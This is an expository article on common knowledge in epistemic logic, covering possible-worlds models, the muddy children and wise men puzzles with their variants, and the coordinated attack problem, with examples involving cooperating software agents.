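# Common knowledge and what AI agents can assume about one another

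## Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and the model behind them

Logicians, philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is weaker and requires only that everyone know the fact. The difference matters when a member of the group has to act on a guess about what the others will do.

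Suppose two software agents look after the same database, and each reads a warning in its own inbox that the latest backup is corrupt. Neither knows that the other has seen it. Agent 1 can safely put off deleting old records, because that precaution makes sense whatever agent 2 does. But suppose the right response is for both to move to a reserve database, and that moving alone is worse than staying put, since the two agents would then write to different copies. Agent 1 has to predict what agent 2 will do, and for all it knows, agent 2 never saw the warning and will stay where it is. Agent 2 has the same problem, so neither can safely move, even though both know all they need to about the backup.

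In this literature, an "agent" is anything that observes, draws conclusions and acts. In the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) find it useful to attribute knowledge even to the wires in a computer.

### The operators

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has a compact notation for the distinctions above. Let p stand for "the backup is corrupt".

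| Written | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K₁p | Agent 1 knows p | Agent 1 has read the warning. |
| Ep | Mutual knowledge: everyone in the group knows p | Both agents have read the warning, each in private. |
| Eᵏp | Mutual knowledge of depth k: "everyone knows that" holds k times over | For k = 2: each agent has also looked into the other's inbox, unnoticed, and found the warning already open. |
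| Cp | Common knowledge: Eᵏp for every k | The operator tells both agents in one conversation, and it is plain to both that both are following. |
| Dp | Distributed knowledge: the group would know p if its members pooled what they know | For another p: agent 1 knows that one of two disks has failed, agent 2 knows that the first disk works, so together they could tell that the second has failed. |

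Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these as a ladder. Common knowledge implies mutual knowledge of every depth, each depth implies the one below it, and at the bottom, if even one member knows p, then p is distributed knowledge. How far apart the rungs are depends on the system. If several processors share one memory and know only what is in it, the ladder collapses, and whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all. If each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, every rung is distinct, and for any two rungs there is some task that the higher one makes possible and the lower one does not. (The puzzle of the muddy children does this for neighbouring depths.)

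Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, uses a series of cases from the philosopher Dan Greco to cast doubt on the idea that two or three levels are enough for practical purposes. A professor asks the students in a class to write down the name of a US state without communicating. If all the names match, and the state is not the one they are in, each student gets $10. Before they start, the professor mentions to the whole class that she grew up in Maine, which gives the students a state to coordinate on. In the next version, she whispers it to each student separately and adds that she is telling nobody else. The students now have mutual knowledge about Maine, but it is not out in the open. Then she whispers to each student that she is telling everybody, but that only this student knows it. That is depth 2. Another layer of whispering gives depth 3, and the process can continue indefinitely.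 Something still seems to be missing each time, so the full hierarchy became the usual benchmark for openness, at least among ideal reasoners.

Lederman does not consider the argument conclusive. People lose track of nested statements, so a reader who feels that openness is missing at depth 4 may only be doubting that real students would follow the whisper. In studies Lederman cites, people were close to chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether some finite depth would be enough for agents that could follow.

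Lederman argues that people routinely hold infinitely many beliefs, which weakens the opposite worry, that finite minds have no room for infinitely many pieces of knowledge. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus also believes that nobody has seen him exactly once, exactly twice, and so on for every number.

### A model with four worlds

Logicians use a possible-worlds model to settle when such statements are true. The model is a set of ways things might be, with a record of which ones each agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a fact if it holds in every world the agent cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) starts with a single agent, Zoe, who cannot see the yard but has good hearing. The hen in the yard always clucks, and the dog never barks. Zoe can rule out every world without a hen, so she knows the hen is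 there. She cannot rule out a world with a dog or one without, so she does not know whether the dog is there.

With two agents, each world must also specify which of them have seen the warning. Suppose the warning reaches at least one agent if the backup is corrupt, and is not sent otherwise. There are then four worlds, and each agent can tell only whether it has seen the warning itself.

| World | Backup | Agent 1 cannot tell it from | Agent 2 cannot tell it from |
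|---|---|---|---|
| *both* have seen the warning | corrupt | *only 1* | *only 2* |
| *only 1* has seen it | corrupt | *both* | *neither* |
| *only 2* has seen it | corrupt | *neither* | *both* |
| *neither* has seen it | fine | *only 2* | *only 1* |

This can be drawn as a square with *both* and *neither* at opposite corners. Let *both* be the actual world. Agent 1 considers two worlds possible, *both* and *only 1*, and the backup is corrupt in each, so K₁p holds. Agent 2 considers *both* and *only 2* possible, and the backup is corrupt in each of those too, so K₂p holds. Ep therefore holds, which means that p is mutual knowledge.

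Mutual knowledge fails at depth 2. Agent 1 cannot rule out *only 1*, and in that world agent 2 could not rule out *neither*, where the backup is fine. So agent 1 has to allow that agent 2 may not know about the backup. K₁K₂p therefore fails, and so do E²p and Cp. This is the problem the two agents had at the start, which we can now check by following lines on the diagram.

Fagin and colleagues state the general rule. A step is a move between two worlds that some member of the group cannot tell apart. Eᵏp holds at a world exactly when p is true in every world reachable in k steps, and Cp holds exactly when p is true in every world reachable in any number of steps. The group has distributed knowledge of p exactly when p is true in every world that no member can rule out. At *both*, agent 1 rules out *only 2* and *neither*, and agent 2 rules out *only 1* and *neither*, so *both* is the one world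 left. The agents therefore have distributed knowledge that both have seen the warning, though neither knows this alone.

Suppose the operator now publicly announces that the backup is corrupt. A public announcement is a true statement that both agents hear and that both know both have heard. It removes the world *neither* from the model. The backup is corrupt in all three remaining worlds, so no chain of steps leads to a world where it isn't, and Cp holds. The agents have learned nothing new about the backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a classroom version in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows until somebody says it aloud.

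Anything true in all the worlds of a model is common knowledge in it. In the square, it is common knowledge that the warning never goes out by mistake, because the model contains no world with a false alarm. Halpern and Moses point out that such facts are common knowledge even among processors that observe nothing. So whoever builds the model decides much of what the agents commonly know before any reasoning starts. If agent 1 doubted whether agent 2's inbox works, the model would need extra worlds in which it does not.

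The square is also so small that two steps reach every corner, so E² and C are equivalent in it. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) cites a general result of this kind by Fischer and Immerman: if each agent has only finitely many possible internal states, common knowledge is equivalent to mutual knowledge of some large enough depth k. The infinity in the definition is therefore not the real obstacle, but k can be so large that the agents could not count up to it.

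There is a way to state common knowledge without the infinite list:

Cp holds exactly when E(p and Cp) holds.

In words, p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both p and that p is common knowledge. This condition refers to itself, but it can be unfolded. If everyone knows p and Cp, then Ep holds. Replacing the inner Cp with its equivalent gives E²p, and repeating the step gives E³p and so on. The equation does not uniquely determine Cp, since a contradiction in its place would also satisfy it, so common knowledge is defined as the weakest statement that satisfies the equation.

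This form comes with a rule that Halpern and Moses call the induction rule. Suppose that whenever a certain event happens, everyone knows that it has happened and everyone knows p. Then p is common knowledge whenever the event happens. We can therefore establish common knowledge by checking this one condition instead of infinitely many levels of what everyone knows about what everyone knows. Lederman quotes Jane Heal's example of such an event. Two people are dining when a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. In Heal's contrasting case, one diner drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it discreetly, and the other sees this but politely pretends not to. Both know about the potato, but the event doesn't ensure that both know that both have noticed.

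### The axioms and logical omniscience

In the square, each agent's uncertainty sorts the worlds into groups, and within a group everything looks the same to that agent. Fagin and colleagues prove that any model built this way obeys four principles:

- Whatever an agent knows is true.
- If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it.
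- If an agent knows p, and knows that p implies q, then it knows q.

The first holds because an agent can never rule out the actual world. The second and third hold because an agent has the same information in every world of a group, so it knows, and fails to know, the same things in all of them. The fourth holds because if p and "p implies q" are both true in every world of the group, so is q. These principles, together with the rule that agents know everything that is true throughout the model, form the system that logicians call S5.

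Philosophers widely accept the first principle and argue about the rest. Timothy Williamson rejects the second as a general rule, arguing that knowledge often rests on slightly inexact observation. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the possible-worlds approach to knowledge, rejected the third. The two introspection principles are easier to defend for a program, because they follow whenever an agent's information alone determines what it can rule out. One still has to choose what counts as its information, and Halpern and Moses discuss using either the complete history of what a processor has observed or only its current internal state. If agent 1 erases the warning from memory, it still knows about the backup when its complete history counts, but may well have forgotten when only its current state does.

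The last principle causes the most trouble because, together with the rule about facts true throughout the model, it implies logical omniscience. This means that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, including every theorem of logic. An agent that knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Hintikka himself called it "clearly inadmissible" to conclude that someone who knows p also knows q merely because q follows from p, since the person may not see the connection.

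Whether this is a defect depends on how the definition is used. Halpern and Moses say explicitly that it ascribes knowledge to a processor that may be unaware of it and has done no computation to obtain it. This suits proofs that a task is impossible, because agents that cannot do the task even when they know every consequence of their information cannot do it at all. The assumption is much riskier for predicting what an agent will do, and nesting makes it worse, because agent 1 must then rely on agent 2, as well as itself, to draw the right conclusions. Halpern and Moses mention an alternative that suits some applications, in which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage.

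### Belief

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false. The usual treatment therefore replaces the first principle with the weaker one that an agent's beliefs do not contradict one another. In the model, the actual world then need not be among the worlds the agent considers possible.

Common belief has the same layered structure as common knowledge, but it can be false. If someone sends a forged warning in a conversation that both agents are following, they may come to a common belief that the backup is corrupt. They can then coordinate a needless move to the reserve database, because coordination requires them to be right about each other but not about the backup.

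A model that combines knowledge and belief needs some care, because assumptions that each look mild can together imply that an agent knows everything it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1986 result by Kraus and Lehmann that derives this from four assumptions: (1) an agent's beliefs are consistent, (2) it believes whatever it knows, (3) if it believes something, it believes that it knows it, and (4) if it does not know something, it knows that it does not. Suppose the agent believes p without knowing p. By (3), it believes that it knows p. By (4), it knows that it does not know p, and by (2) it believes this too. These two beliefs contradict each other, which (1) rules out. Dropping any one of the four assumptions is enough to avoid the conclusion.

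### Where the idea came from

David Hume observed in 1740 that people can only coordinate if they know what to expect of one another. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969), arguing that a convention such as stopping at red lights rests on common knowledge. A driver who knows the rule is not safe unless the other drivers know it too and she can count on that. Lewis's account was about what people have reason to believe, and he later called the term "unfortunate" because what it describes need not be knowledge or even true. The sociologist Morris Friedell had already worked out a mathematical treatment in a 1967 report, which he published in 1969. Stephen Schiffer described a similar idea in 1972 but called it "mutual knowledge", which has caused confusion ever since. Robert Aumann introduced the concept to economics in 1976. Halpern and Moses introduced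 it to computing in a 1984 conference paper, where they also argued that common knowledge cannot, strictly speaking, be attained in practical distributed systems.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme on how AI systems and people can find ways to do better together. It briefly discusses common knowledge in a passage on recursive beliefs, meaning beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and lists the ability to handle such beliefs among the skills cooperation requires. Its definition is looser than the logicians': a fact is common knowledge if agents know it, know that they know it, and so on "to a sufficiently high level". Dafoe and colleagues consider the infinite version probably too strong for humans and describe several ways to relax it, taken from the political scientist Michael Chwe. One is to require confidence above, say,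 90% at each level instead of certainty, and another is to stop at two or three levels. People may also rely on shortcuts such as eye contact, which they treat as establishing every level at once. The paper also cites evidence that humans can manage at least seven levels of recursive mind-reading. This seems to conflict with the near-chance results at six levels that Lederman cites, though the tasks may have differed.

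They also warn that deeper mutual knowledge can do harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. If they play a fixed number of rounds, both defect in the last one because there are no later rounds to influence. Nothing in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The argument reaches the first round only if the players have mutual knowledge of the game's length to a depth at least as great as the number of rounds. With less depth, it stops partway and cooperation can survive.

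## The muddy children and the three wise men

Some children come in from playing outside, and a few of them have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except its own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy," and then asks any child who knows whether it is muddy to step forward. If nobody does, he keeps asking. The children do not talk to one another, and they reason perfectly.

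If k children are muddy, nobody steps forward at the first k − 1 requests, and all the muddy children step forward together at request k. When k is two or more, every child can already see that the father's remark is true, but without it none of them would ever step forward.

### Three children, two of them muddy

The three children are Anne, Bob and Cath, and Anne and Bob are muddy. Three digits describe each possible world, one for each child in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, so the actual world is 110. The eight possible worlds form the corners of a cube. A child is unsure only about its own forehead, so it cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in its own digit. Anne cannot tell 110 from 010, Bob cannot tell it from 100, and Cath cannot tell it from 111.

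| Moment | Worlds left | Who knows their own state in 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | nobody |
| After he speaks | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | nobody |
| After nobody moves at the first request | 110, 101, 011, 111 | Anne and Bob |
| After Anne and Bob step forward at the second request | 110 | all three |

The father's remark rules out 000. At the first request, a child steps forward only if it sees that the other two are clean, which would happen to Anne in 100, to Bob in 010 and to Cath in 001. Nobody steps forward, so everyone can rule out those three worlds. Anne had considered 110 and 010 possible, and only 110 remains, so she knows that she is muddy. Bob can likewise rule out 100, so he knows that he is muddy too. Cath still can't tell whether the world is 110 or 111.

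At the second request Anne and Bob step forward. Nobody would have moved yet in 111, and a different pair would have stepped forward in 101 or 011. Only 110 is left, so Cath knows she is clean and steps forward at the third request.

*Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats each repeated request in the same case as a new public announcement that no child yet knows its own state. Each repetition removes the possible worlds with the fewest muddy children. Software can carry out this procedure, and He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, use the puzzle to calibrate a program that tracks possible worlds during a conversation.

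The general result follows by induction. A single muddy child sees no mud on the others, so she steps forward at the first request. Now suppose that k muddy children always step forward at request k and not before, and let k + 1 children be muddy. Each muddy child sees k muddy foreheads, so she knows that there are either k muddy children or k + 1. If there were k, they would step forward at request k. In either case she expects no one to step forward before then, so the earlier requests don't help her decide. When no one steps forward at request k, she knows that there are k + 1 muddy children and that she is one of them. The other muddy children reason in the same way, so all of them step forward at request k + 1.

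### What the father adds

Let m be the statement that at least one child is muddy. Before the father speaks, all three children know m, because each sees mud on somebody else. But Anne cannot rule out that she is clean. If she were, Bob would see no mud and could not rule out that nobody is muddy. So Anne does not know that Bob knows m.

On the cube, this is a two-step walk from 110 to 010 to 000. With k muddy children, the shortest walk to the world without mud takes k steps, one for each muddy forehead. Before the father speaks, m is therefore mutual knowledge of depth k − 1 but not of depth k. His remark removes 000, so no walk of any length leads to a world where m is false, and m becomes common knowledge. The children need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that depth k is enough for k muddy children and depth k − 1 is not, so the father had to supply only one missing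 level.

Without the father's announcement, the children learn nothing from silence. In the full cube, every world has one neighbour that differs only in Anne's forehead, one that differs only in Bob's, and one that differs only in Cath's. No child knows its own state in any of the eight worlds, so nobody would step forward in any of them. Silence therefore rules out no worlds, and the children know no more at the next request than they did before. Silence is informative only if somebody would have stepped forward in some world that the children still consider possible.

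How the father tells the children also matters. Halpern and Moses point out that his remark would not help if he took each child aside without the others noticing, because each child would hear a fact it already knew and learn nothing about what the others had heard.

*Cheating husbands and other stories* (Moses, Dolev and Halpern, 1986) retells the puzzle with larger numbers. In a city on Atlantis, every wife knows which of the other husbands are unfaithful but not whether her own is. Queen Henrietta I gathers the wives in the town square and announces that at least one husband is unfaithful. She forbids them to discuss the matter and orders any wife who discovers that her husband is unfaithful to shoot him at midnight that day. No one shoots for thirty-nine nights, and on the fortieth night forty wives shoot their husbands.

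For weeks no wife learns anything new about any husband, because each of the forty wives can count thirty-nine unfaithful husbands and knows in advance that the first thirty-eight nights will be quiet. But each silent night changes what is common knowledge among them, as Bhattacharya explains in *Cheating Husbands Puzzles*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Once the queen has spoken, it is common knowledge that there is at least one unfaithful husband. After one silent night it is common knowledge that there are at least two, after two nights at least three, and so on.

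### The three wise men

*Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1987) describes a king who puts a white or black spot on the forehead of each of three wise men. He tells them that at least one spot is white, and in fact all three are. He then repeatedly asks all of them whether they know the colour of their own spot. They answer no twice and yes from then on. This is the same puzzle as the muddy children with three children, all of them muddy.

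In another version, the men answer in turn. *The wise men puzzle*, a blog post, quotes this version from Huth and Ryan. The king has three red hats and two white ones, and he puts one on each man. The first man says that he does not know the colour of his hat, and the second says the same. The third then knows that his hat is red.

Each world is written as three letters, R for red or W for white, in the order in which the men answer. There are only two white hats, so WWW is impossible and seven worlds remain, as they do after the father's remark. The first man would know his colour only if he saw two white hats, so his "no" removes RWW. With both WWW and RWW gone, the second man would know his colour if the third man's hat were white, so his "no" removes RRW and WRW. The third man wears red in all four remaining worlds, so he can answer correctly without seeing the other hats.

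Taking turns changes who learns his own colour. Those four worlds contain every combination of colours for the first two men, so neither ever learns his own, however often the king repeats the questions. When the men answer simultaneously and all the hats are red, all three learn their colours at the same time.

McCarthy also gives a version he calls traditional, in which the king promises his favour to the first man who can name his colour, and after a while the wisest speaks up. This version has no rounds, so the wisest man has to judge whether the others have been silent long enough, which depends on how fast they think. McCarthy declined to formalise this.

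McCarthy's formalisation of the version with repeated questions lists which worlds each man considers possible at each time. A man learns a fact when he narrows the worlds he considers possible to those in which it is true. To represent common knowledge, McCarthy adds a fictitious person who knows whatever the three know jointly. The axioms treat this person like any other, so he needs a spot too. McCarthy made it white after the computer rejected a proof because nobody knew the spot's colour. A proof checker at Stanford then confirmed that the third wise man knows the colour of his own spot after two rounds.

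McCarthy also had to state what the men do not know. In *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975), McCarthy had assumed that the first two men do not know their colours. The later axioms make this provable by requiring each man to start with a possible world for every colour that he cannot rule out from what he sees and what the king said.

### Older versions

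van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, traces the idea to a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais. It describes a party game in which players pinch their neighbours' noses or chins, and anyone who laughs pays a forfeit. Two of the players have secretly blackened their fingers with burnt cork. Their victims laugh all the more, since each thinks that the joke is on somebody else. Van Ditmarsch admits that it takes some goodwill to find a logic puzzle in this.

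The next known versions appear about a century later. In Japan people call the puzzle Dirac's Riddle, apparently because the physicist Paul Dirac told it on a visit in 1929, and a detective novel used it in 1941. The earliest direct statement that van Ditmarsch found after 1900 is Maurice Kraitchik's, from 1942. In it, three philosophers wake up with painted faces and laugh at one another until one of them realises that his own face must be painted too. J. E. Littlewood's 1953 version has three ladies in a railway carriage, and he extends the argument to any number of them. In 1958 George Gamow and Marvin Stern published the story of forty unfaithful wives, which Moses, Dolev and Halpern later changed to unfaithful husbands.

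Van Ditmarsch points out that if one of the laughing philosophers can work out that his face is painted, so can the other two, and it is unclear who should stop laughing first. Kraitchik and Littlewood ask only what one person can conclude. In the muddy children version, the father's repeated request makes the children act at set moments, so the puzzle is about both knowledge and action.

### What the solution assumes

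Trufaș, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle*, spell out much of what the classical solution takes for granted. With McCarthy's point about ignorance and a few others added, the list is:

- The father's announcement is true, and every child hears it.
- Each child sees all the other foreheads correctly and has no other information about its own.
- Nobody's forehead changes during the game.
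- The children respond to each request at the same moment, and all of them see who stepped forward before the next request.
- Each child draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows.
- A child steps forward when it knows its own state, and only then.
- All of this is common knowledge.

Even if Bob hears, sees and reasons perfectly, Anne can draw a conclusion from his silence only if she trusts that he does. If a third child, Cath, is also muddy, Anne must also count on Bob to trust Cath.

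### A different announcement

In *Muddy Waters*, van Ditmarsch (2025) returns to the cube and examines what happens if the father opens with a different true statement. Any statement that removes exactly one world works, such as "At least one of you is clean," which removes 111. Cath sees two muddy foreheads, so she knows that she is clean and steps forward at the first request. She would do so only in the actual world, so Anne and Bob learn that they are muddy and step forward at the second request.

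The children can learn less about themselves from a more informative statement. "Bob or Cath is muddy" removes two worlds, 000 and 100. Bob sees that Cath is clean, so he knows he is muddy and steps forward at once. From this, Cath learns that she is clean. Anne never learns whether she is muddy, because the six remaining worlds form pairs that differ only in her forehead, and Bob and Cath behave identically in both worlds of each pair.

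The outcome may also depend on how much the children can observe of each other's responses. Suppose that the father's statement leaves only 000, 100 and 110. In each of these worlds at least one child already knows its own state: Bob and Cath in 000, Cath alone in 100, and Anne and Cath in 110. The children can tell the three worlds apart if they see who steps forward, but they learn nothing if they hear only that somebody knows. This difference doesn't affect the outcome with the original announcement, and van Ditmarsch had taught such puzzles for years before noticing the difference.

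*Muddy Waters* is mainly about a puzzle that Gerhard Woeginger wrote for a mathematical Advent calendar in 2013. Santa puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes and rings a bell at intervals, and any gnome who knows its own colour must leave at the next ring. Santa says only that he has chosen the colours so that every gnome can work out its own, without saying which colours there are.

Santa's announcement is enough. A gnome whose colour nobody else wore could never work it out, because it could not rule out other colours that it cannot see. So every colour must occur at least twice, and a gnome that sees a colour only once must be wearing it too. Suppose there are twelve gnomes, with two white hats, two black and eight rose. The gnomes in white and black leave at the first ring. If a gnome in rose had been wearing white, the two other gnomes in white would each have seen two white hats and stayed.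 The same goes for black, so all eight gnomes in rose leave at the second ring. Santa's announcement is unusual because its content depends on how well the listeners reason. It would be either false or useless to gnomes who could not rely on one another's logic.

### Letters instead of a meeting

Queen Henrietta II, the next ruler in the story by Moses, Dolev and Halpern, sends letters instead of calling the wives together. Every wife will eventually receive hers, but none knows when the others will receive theirs. In van Ditmarsch's version with three children, the father says he will privately hand each child an envelope containing some true information about the mud.

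If only Anne is muddy, she reads that at least one child is muddy, sees no mud and steps forward. But if Anne and Bob are both muddy, nobody ever moves, even if all three envelopes arrived before the first request. Anne cannot take Bob's silence to mean that he sees mud on her, because he may not have his envelope yet. She is in the same position at every later request. (If envelopes can also get lost, the children face the problem of the two generals.)

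A deadline would fix this. If it is common knowledge that every envelope arrives before the third request, Anne and Bob can infer from silence at the third request what they originally inferred from silence at the first. They then step forward at the fourth request instead of the second. So the announcement does not have to reach everyone at once, as long as it is common knowledge that everyone will have it by a certain time.

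It is more dangerous for the children to assume that the envelopes arrived together when they did not. Suppose that only Anne is muddy and her envelope is late, so she stays where she is at the first request. Bob, who sees mud only on her, concludes that she must see some on him. Cath reasons the same way about herself. At the second request both step forward and wrongly declare themselves muddy, because their reasoning, though valid, began from the false assumption that Anne's envelope had arrived with theirs.

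The responses need not be simultaneous either. Trufaș and colleagues replace the father's rounds with messages that may arrive at any time. Each message contains the sender's name, a round number and a status, which is "muddy", "clean" or "unknown". A child whose status is unknown at round r knows that there are more than r muddy children, and must see more than r of them itself, since otherwise it would know its own state. If Anne receives a message from Bob with round 0 and status "unknown", she knows that he sees at least one muddy child. She can see that Cath is clean, so she concludes that she is muddy herself, as she would otherwise have done from the first silence.

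A message that arrives late is still true, so the children do not need a shared clock or synchronised rounds. They do reveal more, because once a child has worked out whether it is muddy, its message gives the exact number of muddy children it can see. The scheme still requires every child to send truthful messages and to take the father's remark into account from the start.

Moses, Dolev and Halpern vary the communication further. In one version the wives pass messages around a ring, and in another they may exchange a little extra information to reach the result faster.

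### Mistakes, disobedience and a bucket of water

One child's error can mislead children who reason correctly. In an example from van Ditmarsch's history, Anne and Bob are muddy, and Anne wrongly steps forward at the first request. Bob infers that she saw no mud, so he concludes that he is clean and steps forward at the second request. Cath is not fooled, because she sees two muddy foreheads and knows that nobody could have known at the first request whether they were muddy. Poor eyesight can have a similar effect. If Bob has lost his glasses and sees no mud on Anne, he will think he is the only muddy child and step forward at once, and Anne will wrongly conclude that she is clean.

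In the reign of Henrietta IV, some wives disobey and let their husbands live. If everyone knows that this may happen, silence has two explanations. Suppose it is common knowledge that at most one child always refuses to step forward, but not which one. Anne sees mud only on Bob, and he stays put at the first request. Either he sees mud on her, or he is the one who refuses. She cannot tell which, so she stays put too. With three muddy children, each knows that two muddy children would also have stayed put, so they learn nothing when nobody steps forward in later rounds. One possible refuser therefore stops the process whenever two or more children are muddy.

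Van Ditmarsch reports that the obedient wives can still succeed if it is common knowledge that at least one wife obeys. For the induction to work, this must mean at least one wife whose husband is unfaithful. In the children's version, it must be certain that at least one muddy child will step forward, no matter which one or how many are muddy.

The father can also spoil the puzzle by washing one of the children. Suppose Anne and Bob are muddy, and after announcing that somebody is muddy, the father empties a bucket of water over Anne in front of everyone. Anne now knows that she is clean and steps forward at the first request. She would have done so whether or not Bob was muddy, so Bob learns nothing from it and never finds out that he is muddy. But if Anne was clean all along and Bob and Cath are the muddy ones, Bob and Cath still step forward at the second request as usual, and from this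 Anne learns that she was clean before the father washed her.

### Children who may not draw the inference

Each additional muddy child adds another level of reasoning about what one child thinks another would conclude. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) construct a logic for agents that can follow this nested reasoning only to a fixed depth. They use it to derive upper and lower bounds on the depth the children need.

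The children can solve the puzzle without nested reasoning about one another's thoughts if they all follow one rule: a child who sees j muddy foreheads steps forward at request j + 1 if nobody has done so by the end of request j. A correct answer to the standard puzzle is therefore weak evidence of nested reasoning, which matters when researchers give the puzzle to language models.

Even if all the children reason perfectly, doubting that the others do can leave a child unsure whether she is muddy. Suppose that Anne and Bob are the only children and both are muddy. Anne thinks that if she were clean, Bob would infer that he is muddy and step forward at the first request with probability r. Before he responds, she thinks she is equally likely to be muddy or clean.

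If Anne is muddy, Bob sees the mud and is certain to stay put. If she is clean, he stays put with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, after he stays put her probability of being muddy is

½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 1 if she has complete confidence in Bob, 0.91 for r = 0.9 and 0.67 for r = 0.5. If she has no confidence in him, it stays at one half, as if he were not there. The same calculation covers other doubts about Bob, because it depends on how likely he would be to step forward if she were clean. To do so, he would need to hear the father, see her forehead, draw the inference and respond honestly. If Anne gives each of these an independent probability of 0.97, r is 0.89.

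With a third muddy child, Cath, the first silence doesn't help Anne, because Bob and Cath see mud on each other whether or not she is muddy. If she were clean, Bob would step forward at the second request, provided that he reasons correctly and trusts Cath to have done so. Suppose Anne gives each of these conditions probability r, independently of the other. Bob would then step forward with probability r² if she were clean, and his silence alone raises her probability of being muddy to 1/(2 − r²), which is 0.84 for r = 0.9 and 0.57 for r = 0.5. With a fourth muddy child, r² becomes r³ and the two figures fall to 0.79 and 0.53.

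Anne can also watch Cath, which helps if Bob and Cath fail independently. The chance that both would stay put if Anne were clean is then (1 − r²)². Given both silences, Anne's probability of being muddy is 0.97 for r = 0.9, which is higher than in the two-child case, and 0.64 for r = 0.5, which is lower. But the failures may well not be independent. If Bob and Cath were copies of the same program and always failed together, Cath's silence would add nothing, and Anne's probability would again be 0.84 for r = 0.9 and 0.57 for r = 0.5.

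These figures assume that Bob trusts Cath either completely or not at all. He might instead have the same partial doubt about her that Anne has about him. With r = 0.9 and Anne clean, he would then be only 91% sure of being muddy when the father asks for the second time. The father asked for children who know, so if Bob takes him literally, he stays where he is even though he has made no mistake. If Anne realises this, she remains at even odds of being muddy after the second silence and every later one.

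## Two generals and a messenger who may be lost

The muddy children lacked one level of mutual knowledge, and their father could supply it because they all heard him together. Agents that can only send one another messages have nobody who can address them all together. The standard illustration of this difficulty is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978 and Halpern and Moses later analysed in terms of knowledge.

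Two divisions of an army hold two hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They win if both attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals, A and B, have made no plan, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who normally takes an hour to get across but may get lost in the dark or be captured. Tonight he gets through every time. How long will the generals need to arrange their attack?

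They never manage it. A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that he does, so she will not attack. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, and if it didn't, A will not attack. So B needs an acknowledgement of his acknowledgement, and then A needs one for that. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the general who sent it does not know that it arrived.

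### Why no number of messages is enough

Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979 that every way of exchanging messages fails, not just the one in the story. A protocol gives each general a rule for what to send and whether to attack, based on what that general has seen so far. If any message may be lost, and the protocol never lets one general attack alone or either general attack when no messages arrive, then neither general ever attacks.

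The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the time of the attack. If none arrive, there is no attack, by assumption. Now suppose that nobody attacks when k or fewer messages arrive, and consider a night on which k + 1 arrive, the last of them from A to B. Compare it with a night that is the same up to that point, except that the last messenger and anyone sent after him get lost. A receives the same messages on both nights, so she does the same thing on both. On the second night at most k messages arrive, so she does not attack. She therefore does not attack on the first night either, and neither does B, because the protocol never lets him attack alone.

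Halpern and Moses trace this failure to common knowledge by proving that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose both are attacking. A's actions depend only on what she has seen, so she is attacking in every world she cannot tell apart from the actual one. Since the protocol is correct, B is attacking in all those worlds too, so A knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, B knows this too. So whenever both attack, everyone knows that both are attacking, and by the induction rule this makes it common knowledge.

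They then show that messages cannot produce this common knowledge if delivery is not guaranteed. Delivery is not guaranteed, in their sense, if it is always possible that no further message will arrive, and if an agent who has heard nothing for a while must allow that nobody else has heard anything either. In such a system, the facts that are common knowledge at any time are exactly those that would have been common knowledge if no message had arrived. Some facts can still become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. But without messages the generals would not be attacking, so it can never be common knowledge that they are attacking.

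Unlike the muddy children, the generals need more than any finite depth of mutual knowledge, though they can reach any given depth if enough messages arrive. Letting them attack at different times does not help, because no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Halpern and Moses point out that a protocol can still make it highly likely that the other will attack.

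### When every message arrives

Common knowledge can be impossible to attain even when delivery is guaranteed. Halpern and Moses show that their result still holds if messages may take arbitrarily long. Even a strict limit on the delay may not be enough, for example when A's message reaches B either at once or after exactly one second, the message does not include the time she sent it, and the two have no shared clock.

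One second after A sends the message, she knows that B has it. But B doesn't know whether it arrived at once or took a second, so he must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that A knows he has it. A doesn't know either, so she must wait two seconds after sending it to be sure that B is sure. Each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. Fagin and colleagues note that the argument still works if the uncertainty is a nanosecond.

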